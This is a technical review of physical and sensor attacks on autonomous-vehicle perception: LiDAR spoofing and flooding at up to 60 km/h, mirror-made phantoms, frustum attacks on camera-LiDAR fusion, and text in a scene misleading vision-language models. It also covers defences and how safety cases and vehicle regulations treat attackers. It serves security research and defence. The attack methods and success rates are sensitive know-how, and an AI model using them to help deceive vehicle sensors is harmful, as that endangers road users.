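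A camera can provide a separate check on a robot's estimate of its own motion and of the objects around it. In *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, Xu, Deng and Zhang pick out distinctive points in an image, such as corners, and predict where they should appear in the next image if the estimate is right. A large average error suggests that it is wrong. They designed the method to detect hidden obstacles, wrong labels and false data about the robot's own position and movement. It detected up to 99.5% of attacks within 100 milliseconds, and the check itself uses geometry rather than a neural network.

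The same principle ought to apply to some frustum attacks, though this would need testing. In one of the 2022 scenes, a car stood still 35 metres away while false LiDAR points made it seem to rush towards the victim. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide should grow from 51 pixels across at 35 metres to 90 pixels at 20 metres. If the car stays the same size in the image, the motion reported by the LiDAR is wrong. The ratio between the two widths is the same for any vehicle, so the software doesn't need the car's actual width. The check does depend on a change in the reported distance, however, and a steady false distance would provide much less evidence of an attack.

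### Errors in the camera graph

The scene-graph method detects an attack only if the vision-language model describes the unaltered image correctly. Hallyburton and Pajic found that their model could infer 3D relations from a 2D image in the scenes they present, but they did not measure how often it was wrong. They also describe such models as "unbounded in output space", meaning the model can answer in any words. It might call the van a "vehicle" or write "ahead of" where the LiDAR rules use "in front of", so the software would have to recognise that the two graphs agree.

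Chen and colleagues studied a different task and found that the answers of vision-language models were often unstable and included things that were not in the scene. Accuracy also depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's o3 classified 39.2% of the augmented-reality videos correctly, far fewer than Gemini 2.5. CADAR compensates for such errors by combining each new answer with earlier ones. In a test on 12 videos, removing this step reduced accuracy on altered objects from about 81% to about 55%. A scene graph built from a single image cannot be corrected this way, because there are no earlier answers to combine it with.

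Much stronger models have since replaced these 2025 ones, so the percentages do not show the limit of what the approach can achieve. Their speed is a separate problem, which Waymo's engineers still criticised in 2026. A car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre in the 37 milliseconds that PhySense needs, and 14 metres in one second. A graph that takes a second to build could still help the vehicle decide how far to trust its LiDAR over the next few seconds, but it would often be ready too late to prevent emergency braking.

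The smaller models that Hallyburton and Pajic plan to train would be faster and could use a fixed list of relations. But they would also be neural networks trained on examples, and the architecture is supposed to make up for the weaknesses of such networks.

### Attacks that keep the scene consistent

Researchers have also attacked checks that use context. Such checks might reject an image that seems to contain both a bus and a toothbrush, because the two rarely occur together. Xu and colleagues point out that these checks can miss a traffic light mislabelled as a traffic sign, since either belongs on a street. In 2022, Cai and colleagues weakened context checks with attacks that kept several objects in a scene consistent with one another.

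This is a direct problem for the scene-graph architecture's proposed check of each graph against common-sense knowledge. The comparison between sensors is harder to pass, because the altered LiDAR graph must match the relations in an unaltered camera image and not just look plausible. In each of the three reported scenes, though, only one object had moved. The calculation of displacements over 40 metres allowed every object to move but did not require the relations to stay the same. It is therefore unknown how far an attacker could displace objects if all of them could move but their relations had to stay the same. A fair test of the defence would have to include attackers who know about it.

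Text in a scene is another weakness, because vision-language models read words as well as recognising objects. Misleading text has fooled such models in driving systems. Chen and colleagues give the example of "FREE PARKING" laid over a "NO PARKING" sign, which could mislead both people and perception software. An object detector that only draws boxes does not respond to the meaning of text, so building the camera graph with a vision-language model gives attackers another way to attack the system.

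Supporters do not claim that these checks are unbeatable. Hallyburton and Pajic say that comparing sensors improves security if attackers cannot consistently compromise all of them at once. Yu and colleagues concede that PhySense is "not bulletproof", but argue that an attacker would have to alter an object's size, texture and behaviour together, and keep the changes consistent over time. That would be very hard for someone with a roadside laser, who would also have to deceive a camera, but easier for someone who had compromised the vehicle's software and could alter several data streams. In GuardAI's tests on recorded images, a single patch designed against both a visible-light and an infrared camera suppressed detection in both cameras and in the combined system, though the effect on the infrared camera was smaller.

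How much an extra check adds also depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Two checks that each miss 20% of attacks will together miss 4% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if the same attacks defeat both. A scene graph and a distance estimate from the same photograph are unlikely to fail independently, because glare, darkness or a misleading image could affect both. Extra checks can also add false alarms. If two independent checks each raise a false alarm in 5% of clean scenes, and either one can trigger a response, together they would interrupt almost 10% of those scenes.

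## Whether the attacks work on moving vehicles

Most of the attack results so far measure errors in a detector's output. An attack can cause these errors without changing how the car drives, because the tracker may filter them out or they may be irrelevant to the planned path. On a road, the attacker must also create the false data with physical equipment aimed at a moving sensor.

### From a physical action to an accident

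*SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes these problems as two gaps. The first is between the attacker's physical action, such as putting a sticker on a sign or firing a laser, and the change it must cause in the model's input. The second is between the model's error and an accident. For example, a missed object may be too far away to matter for emergency braking, and a tracker can keep following an object through a few missed detections. Dreossi and colleagues allowed for this with the 2-metre rule in their braking study.

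Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers that tried to bridge these gaps. More than 86% targeted perception, and none studied the software that predicts other road users' movements or plans the car's path. They also tested attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector and for the whole vehicle "often contradict each other", so a detector's error rate is a poor guide to whether the car will stop.

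Studies that follow an attack through to a driving failure are still rare. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with 9,748 search results and ended with 21 papers they considered highly relevant. They cite earlier work in which attacks fooled a model but not the vehicle, largely because the attackers ignored physical properties such as the car's steering rate and the position of its sensors.

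In commercial cars, the software around the perception network strongly affects whether an attack works. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a 2024 study of commercial systems, found that many of them remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If an attack hides the sign in 95% of frames, the frames are independent and the car has 20 chances to detect the sign, it stays hidden throughout only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

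The same memory could help an attacker who wants the car to report a false sign, because one success may be enough. With a success rate of 5% per frame, the chance of at least one success in 20 frames is 64%. According to a summary on daily.dev, some published attacks achieved 100% success against one function of a commercial system, but the results did not generalise.

### Which errors reach the brakes

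In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo, Mao, Pajic and Reiter examined 121 papers from 2015 to 2025. For each attack, they drew a graph of the route from the sensor through detection, tracking, prediction and planning to a physical result. Each step depends on conditions, such as the error lasting for several frames or the LiDAR data outweighing the camera data in fusion. Two experts drew each graph separately, then resolved their differences.

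The graphs show where an attack could fail but not how often it would. Fifteen security researchers each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each measure of accuracy, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty.

A false object usually has to appear close to the vehicle to cause hard braking. A real object at that distance returns a dense set of points, which is hard to imitate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that creating false objects less than 5 metres away remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

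They consider a moving false object at medium range more feasible. If a false car 20 metres away seems to approach at 10 metres per second, the prediction software will calculate that it will arrive in two seconds, and the planner may brake before any false point has appeared nearby. The 2022 tracking scene, in which a false car accelerated towards the victim, is an example. However, the false points must stay together and move smoothly over many scans, and whether they can depends heavily on the LiDAR.

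Mao and Pajic also co-wrote the 2022 frustum study, so these doubts about feasibility come partly from researchers who helped to establish the threat. According to the review, the frustum attack made false LiDAR data dominate the fused result. But of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, the review found that researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion, so for most of the others it is unknown whether a second sensor would have stopped them.

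Real driving software also contains safeguards that simplified research systems leave out. Earlier attacks fooled a neural network into wrong predictions, but Apollo uses that network only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths objects' paths and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack used small errors in a parked car's position to produce a false prediction of movement, but Apollo would not have predicted movement for a stationary car.

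Software that runs after the perception network can also make an error worse. In a test on nuScenes data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated it as a new object and discarded the car's history, so the prediction software had too little data to forecast the car's path. The team applied the wrong label directly, so the test shows how the error spreads but not how easily an attacker could cause it.

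### What newer LiDARs prevent

Researchers had based their assumptions about LiDAR spoofing mainly on one older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) measured attacks on nine LiDARs. In a comparison of seven sensors, an attacker could place false points in a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16. The frustum study and others had assumed that attackers could do this.

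The other older sensor in the comparison fires two lasers at once, so its false points appear in pairs at the same distance. The five newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable form. Manufacturers added these features mainly to stop LiDARs interfering with each other.

With variable timing, the attacker has to guess when the LiDAR will fire. If the guess is wrong by Δt, the false point's distance is wrong by

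error = c × Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light. An error of 10 billionths of a second moves the point by 1.5 metres. Across five sensors with variable timing, the standard deviation of this error ranged from 1.5 metres to 110 metres. At the upper end, points intended to form a car would be spread over a distance far longer than the car.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues then tested simulated false cars, placed 0 to 14 metres away, on LiDAR-only detectors. The attacks succeeded at least 88% of the time on average without variable timing, which cut the average to 34% or less for most detectors. Recognisable pulses, at the level of complexity the team had measured, reduced success by only about 3%. They gave strong protection only when they limited the attacker to around 10 false points. The team used a generous standard, counting any overlap between the detected box and the false car as a success.

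These results are mixed for the frustum attack. Random clusters worked about as well as car-shaped patterns in 2022, so the attacker may not need to control the exact shape. But the points still have to gather near a chosen distance, and a timing error that shifts them by tens of metres would prevent that. On the VLP-16, however, the 2022 study simulated larger position errors than Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured, and these larger errors generally lowered the simulated success rates.

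The measurements also affect the dispute about pattern matching. The team could place more than 6,000 false points on the VLP-16, well above the roughly 1,500 at which Sun and colleagues had expected defences in the detector to fail. An attacker who can reproduce a whole car does not need the detector to accept sparse fragments, so retraining it would do little to protect this older sensor.

### Tests at up to 60 km/h

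The physical test in the 2022 frustum study used a stationary LiDAR 5 metres from the spoofer, and no earlier spoofing test had targeted a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a LiDAR on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, starting when the car was about 110 metres away. A person drove the car on a flat, straight private road, and the pedestrian the attack was meant to hide stood 2 metres to the side of the lane.

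The attack hides objects by flooding the LiDAR with false returns, so it doesn't need to place points in a chosen pattern. The team tested it on two newer LiDARs, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128. The AT128 checks the form of returning pulses, and the attack on it used partial knowledge of how it scans. The table shows how often each sensor's detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, with and without the attack.

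| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

For the Horizon, the effect is large at every distance. For the AT128, it is clear beyond 50 metres but disappears between 20 and 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres, excluding reaction time. With a one-second reaction time, the vehicle would need about 37 metres to stop. The Horizon result therefore covers all the distances at which a car would have to detect the pedestrian and start braking.

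The team also tested false objects at 60 km/h, but on an older LiDAR with a predictable scan. They produced a false wall with about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that attackers could produce a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16, because a false wall requires much less control over the pattern than a false car does.

In separate tests, Autoware, an open-source driving program, controlled the vehicle. At 5 km/h, the vehicle failed to detect an inflatable car and drove into it. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there while the attack continued. The 60 km/h tests measured detection with a human driver, and the automated driving tests ran at 15 km/h or less, so no experiment tested an automated response at high speed.

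Autoware's detector in these tests grouped nearby LiDAR points into clusters and treated each cluster as an object, without using a neural network. The vehicle stopped for the wall because the false points formed a cluster, and it hit the inflatable car because most of that car's points were gone. Both failures support the view that the weakness lies in the sensor's measurements, since this detector made the same kinds of error as neural networks.

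Before publishing, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues informed companies that use LiDAR in highly automated cars, and noted that vehicles such as Waymo's may have their own defences. They expect the flooding attack to be fairly easy to notice because it leaves a distinctive random pattern, and suggest a vehicle could slow down when the pattern appears. *From Lab to Road* (2025), the team's later journal article, also covers detecting the attacks.

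Detecting the attack does not recover the missing data about the pedestrian. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, published in 2026, cites earlier findings that existing countermeasures do not prevent a vehicle from missing pedestrians. It says the flooded point cloud is close to random noise and has too little structure left to recover the scene. The paper therefore uses the full returning light signal, as *Ghost-FWL* does.

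Researchers still disagree about how practical spoofing is on the road. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which studies malicious software inside LiDARs, argues that laser spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it needs precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor. The 60 km/h tests show that a well-equipped team can solve the aiming problem on a straight, flat road. The test system did not adjust its aim vertically, so the result may not extend to hilly or uneven roads.

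False points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many vehicles estimate their position by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier ones, which works best among buildings and other distinctive shapes. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) disrupted this process even in such places, in simulations and in a physical test. They cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres could take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. Their defence compares the LiDAR's estimate with readings from motion sensors that an outside laser cannot affect, and detected the resulting errors with more than 90% accuracy.

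### Mirrors instead of lasers

An attacker can also create false LiDAR points without sending any signal, using the kind of reflection that *MirrorGuard* tries to detect. If a flat mirror sends a pulse on to another surface, the LiDAR records the distance as

recorded distance = (LiDAR to mirror) + (mirror to surface)

If the mirror is 6 metres away and the surface it reflects is 4 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR records a point 10 metres away, behind the mirror. Varying the timing of the pulses or making them recognisable does not prevent this, because the echo comes from the LiDAR's own pulse.

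*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a car running Autoware and CenterPoint, a neural detector. CenterPoint reported the reflection as a vehicle with 65% to 74% confidence, depending on the size of the mirrored area. With the smallest area, it reported an unknown object, which the rest of the software still treated as an obstacle. The car drove itself at 8 km/h on a closed site and stopped whenever the attack produced a phantom object. Depending on the mirror's angle, it either stopped well before the turn or braked abruptly partway through it.

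In a driving simulator, a car braked for the phantom and the car behind ran into it. This happened in all three reported mirror arrangements. The car behind used simple rules to keep its distance, and a more cautious one might have stopped in time.

The team also used a mirror to hide a traffic cone from a stationary car 4 metres away. The cone vanished from the point cloud at every angle tested, and the software marked the space as free. The mirror stood between the LiDAR and the cone, so it might also have hidden the cone from an ordinary camera, but the camera could have detected the mirror.

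Detection in these experiments relied on LiDAR, so the phantom did not have to match anything in a camera image. Yahia and colleagues propose comparing LiDAR detections with other sensors, and found that a thermal camera recorded no heat difference where the phantom appeared. The mirror attack therefore resembles naive spoofing. It is much cheaper than laser spoofing, but nobody has shown that it works as well when the vehicle also checks camera images.

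### Hiding objects from fused sensors

A false object such as a wall may cause hard braking after a few frames, but a real object such as a pedestrian must stay hidden long enough that the tracker does not recover its path. This is partly why the high success rates at 60 km/h matter.

A camera could still defeat such an attack if it detects the pedestrian and the fusion software accepts that detection. But if the software requires LiDAR points for every object, or gives LiDAR much more weight than the camera, the pedestrian may disappear from the combined output too. The 60 km/h tests used LiDAR-only detectors, so they don't show whether the attack would work against a system that also uses cameras.

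Other attacks, such as the 2022 frustum attack, have hidden objects from fusion detectors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe another attack in which a specially shaped physical object misleads the camera and the LiDAR together, avoiding a disagreement between the sensors that fusion might expose.

Fusion can also lose an object when both sensors supply genuine data but from different times. Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data sent to BEVFusion, a widely used camera-LiDAR detector, by one second. In one example, the detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead and misplaced others. Earlier research had usually tested delays below half a second. The example shows that BEVFusion depends on timing, but a complete vehicle might already guard against this by comparing measurement times and rejecting data this old.

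### Evidence from closed sites

The driving tests of laser spoofing took place on private roads, and the mirror tests at a closed site. They show that some attacks can affect a moving vehicle, but not how often, if ever, someone has deliberately attacked a car this way on a public road. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues see no major technical barrier to such an attack with their system, though they describe it as costly. Their strongest results at speed are for hiding objects from LiDAR. The frustum attack has a more specific effect, a false position that agrees with a camera, and no one has published a physical test of this on a moving vehicle with camera-LiDAR fusion.

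## What a safety case for perception would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this vehicle can drive itself on these roads without unreasonable risk", and divides it into narrower claims until test results or analyses can support each one. New UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to make such a case, using claims, arguments and evidence to show that a vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or assessor reviews the result (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

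### The claim that an Lp result supports

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison kept 75.28% accuracy under the 8/255 pixel limit. In a safety case, this supports the claim that the model labels about three in four small photographs correctly under the attacks tested. To reach a claim about a car, an engineer would also have to show that:

- the photographs resemble what the car's camera records
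- the tests came close to the worst possible attack
- real attackers keep to the pixel limit
- a correct label comes with a correct position
- the remaining errors do not cause dangerous driving

A certificate would establish only the second point. The third is false for LiDAR spoofing, because the spoofer adds points to the LiDAR point cloud without changing the image.

An Lp robustness result could still support part of the safety case. If an attacker might slightly alter camera data on its way to the car's computer, a test of the car's own camera detector against changes within the Lp bound would be relevant. The safety case would have to specify that attacker and include other evidence for its remaining claims.

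### Standards for hazards and standards for attackers

Vehicle standards treat accidents and attacks separately, and deceiving a sensor from the roadside fits neither category well. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector mistaking a reflection in a window for a pedestrian. Its scope excludes cybersecurity threats, so it does not cover the same error if an attacker caused it.

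EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles make a similar division. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) treats false and missed detections as matters of "operational safety", along with fog, sunlight and foreseeable misuse. For attacks, the original text, which the Commission has since amended, requires protection from "unauthorised access" under the UN's cybersecurity regulation. An attacker can aim a laser at a LiDAR or put a mirror beside the road without accessing the vehicle's systems.

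That cybersecurity regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), is in force and comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires an "exhaustive risk assessment" and lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The example of manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The listed remedy is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not stop a laser, but manufacturers must find another remedy if a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. The entries on "spoofing" cover false messages, such as satellite navigation signals, not false laser echoes. An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) was meant to improve the explanations and examples for these threats.

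The regulation sets no limit on what an attacker can do. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard on vehicle cybersecurity. That standard provides a method for building a threat model but not the model itself. Engineers can rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity it needs. One manufacturer could rate laser spoofing as impractical because it is costly and hard to aim, while another could rate it feasible because of the tests at 60 km/h.

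The documents written for AI leave the same choice open. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, gives guidance on building a safety argument for AI components. It covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and hardware errors, but does not specify an attacker to defend against. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems*, which covers design, testing and monitoring after release, only "outlines cybersecurity considerations". The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. It is voluntary and provides terms for describing a threat model, but it sets no limits for a car.

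Article 15 of the EU AI Act has the most suitable wording because it does not limit attacks to small changes. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, and its list of attacks includes inputs designed to make a model err. But the article does not bind carmakers directly. The Act leaves cars to vehicle-approval law, and the Commission only has to take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

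### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems. One of them, Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

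The other is a global technical regulation, a template for a wider group of countries that includes the United States and China. Each country decides whether to adopt it, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA is also updating its own voluntary guidance. A document list from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, includes safety cases among the guidance's possible chapters and shows that comments are open until July 2027.

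Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the template does not prescribe a single performance metric. A meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* similarly describes both texts as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". This flexibility lets a manufacturer present evidence about attacks that no standard test covers, but the reviewer has to notice if the evidence covers only small pixel changes.

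GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance on reporting cyber incidents. The proposed guidance refers to threats to safety-relevant control units and defers to Regulation 155 where it applies. A laser can make a LiDAR record false points without compromising any control unit, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer would have to report such an attack under that wording.

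Regulators have also begun discussing systems in which one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. In a paper for an October 2026 meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raises concerns about tracing such a system's decisions and finding the cause of an accident. Such a system may also produce no separate camera and LiDAR detections for a reviewer to compare.

### A worked claim about hard braking

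Suppose a manufacturer claims that its vehicle will not brake hard for an object that is not there. Nobody can test this until the manufacturer defines "hard", the driving conditions and the attacker. A testable version might be:

*On dry urban roads at up to 50 km/h, the vehicle will not brake harder than 4 m/s² for an absent object, even if an attacker adds up to 200 LiDAR points. The attacker cannot alter the camera images or the vehicle's software.*

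The European Commission's rules set the braking limit as the aim for a vehicle bringing itself to a safe stop. Sun and colleagues assumed the 200-point limit in 2020.

The manufacturer would have to justify the 200-point limit for this vehicle's LiDAR, because Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues injected more than 6,000 false points into an older LiDAR. It would need physical tests on the same LiDAR model, including tests in motion. The claim should state whether it covers attacks with mirrors as well as lasers. To exclude attacks on the software, the manufacturer would need evidence about its suppliers, whose risks UNECE already requires manufacturers to manage.

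Tests of the detector should range from loose clusters to complete copies of a car, both on open road and in line with real vehicles. If 300 independent tests produce no hard braking, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of hard braking is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This bound holds only for attacks like those tested. An average pass rate is not enough, because an attacker can choose the worst case. A vehicle that passes 98% of all tests might fail every time at one particular distance. Millions of kilometres of ordinary driving would add little evidence, because they contain few or no attacks.

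At least one consistency check must compare distances, not just directions. The manufacturer must also show that the check does not discard real objects, including unusual vehicles and cars on slopes.

**Tracking.** A tracker might ignore an object until it has appeared in five scans in a row. If a detector accepts a false car in half of all scans, independently, the chance that it does so in any given five consecutive scans is about 3%. But over 100 scans, or ten seconds at ten scans a second, the chance of at least one such run is about 81%. The evidence should therefore cover an attack's full duration and include false cars that move smoothly.

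**Fallback behaviour.** When the checks disagree, the vehicle can keep checking only while it still has room to stop. From 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), braking at 4 m/s² takes

13.9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 24 metres

If an object appears 40 metres ahead, the vehicle has about 1.1 seconds before it must start braking at that rate. At 20 metres, it would have to brake at 4.8 m/s² or more to stop in time, even if it reacted at once. For false objects that close, the vehicle can keep the braking claim only by rejecting them almost immediately or by risking a collision with a real object.

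A gentle stop can also satisfy the claim without defeating the attack. Under the European Commission's 2022 text, a vehicle that has stopped as a fallback may leave that state only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. An attacker who keeps creating the false object could keep the vehicle stopped, as the false wall did with the Autoware vehicle. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about how long an attacker can block the road.

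After release, the manufacturer would need records that distinguish attacks from ordinary errors. The Commission's 2022 rules require the vehicle to log the start of emergency braking or a fallback stop, with the time, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. They do not list camera images or LiDAR scans, which an investigator would probably need to recognise a false object. UNECE separately requires vehicles to provide data for analysing attempted and successful attacks, which gives authorities a reason to ask for more data.

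Attacks can also corrupt monitoring data. In a European Commission study listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a vehicle calculates that distance from falsified LiDAR data, the monitoring system will record the same error as the driving software.

### Checks that share a blind spot

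Regulation 155 suggests correlating data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data, but it does not specify what to compare. A manufacturer could follow the suggestion by comparing camera and LiDAR bounding boxes in the image and still leave the vehicle vulnerable to the frustum attack. A second check adds little if it discards the same information as the first or depends on the same component.

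| Checks that seem independent | What they share | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of camera and LiDAR boxes; stereo comparison in the 2D image | Neither compares distance | A false car in line with a real one |
| Tracker's gate; speed calculated from LiDAR scans | Positions from one LiDAR | A false car that moves smoothly |
| Scene graph; distance estimated from the image | One camera image | Glare, darkness or an altered image |
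| Two LiDARs of the same model | Supplier and software | A compromise in the supply chain |
| Unpredictable laser pulses; authenticated sensor messages | Neither verifies the path the light took | A reflection in a mirror |

Even a partly shared blind spot removes much of the benefit of combining checks. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. Half of those misses (5% of all attacks) come from a blind spot the checks share, and the rest are independent. Together the checks would miss about 5.3% of attacks, compared with 1% if all their misses were independent. A third check with the same blind spot would reduce this only to about 5.0%. An attacker who knew about the blind spot could use it every time, and all three checks would miss every attack.

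A safety case should identify the sensors, software and assumptions that each check depends on. Testers should also attack the checks together, because separate detection rates do not show whether one attack can defeat them all.

### The cost of excess caution

A vehicle could satisfy the braking claim by ignoring every doubtful object, but it would then hit some real ones. In the 2022 tests, ShadowCatcher rejected most real objects. The manufacturer must therefore also claim that the vehicle brakes for real objects, and test both claims with the same software and settings.

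The balance depends on the harm from each error. Let p be the probability that an object is real, H the harm from hitting it and B the harm from braking for nothing, including the risk of a collision from behind. Braking causes less expected harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + H)

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability that a detected pedestrian is real exceeds about 0.1%. A check that gives 99% confidence that the pedestrian is not real would not justify driving on, because the remaining 1% chance is ten times the threshold.

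Attacks are also rare, so most alarms will probably be false. Suppose, hypothetically, that attackers are present in one of every 100,000 hours of driving, and that a check detects 99% of their attacks and raises a false alarm once every 1,000 hours. In a million hours, it would raise about 10 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. A vehicle that deleted an object after every alarm could then ignore up to 1,000 real objects to avoid about 10 fake ones.

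A vehicle that stopped at every alarm would hit fewer objects ahead, but it could also disrupt traffic. The European Commission's rules require vehicles both to brake for obstacles that suddenly appear and to avoid disrupting traffic. The draft UN regulation also addressed unreasonable disruption. Under guidance proposed by the UK, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), normal manoeuvres such as slowing for traffic lights do not breach that requirement. Repeated stops on a clear road would be harder to defend.

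Slowing down early is often a better response to a doubtful distant object. If the vehicle slows from 50 to 30 km/h, the distance it needs to stop at 4 m/s² falls from 24 metres to about 9, which leaves more time to resolve the disagreement between sensors. This helps little when an object first appears close ahead, because the vehicle must choose almost at once between braking hard and risking a collision.
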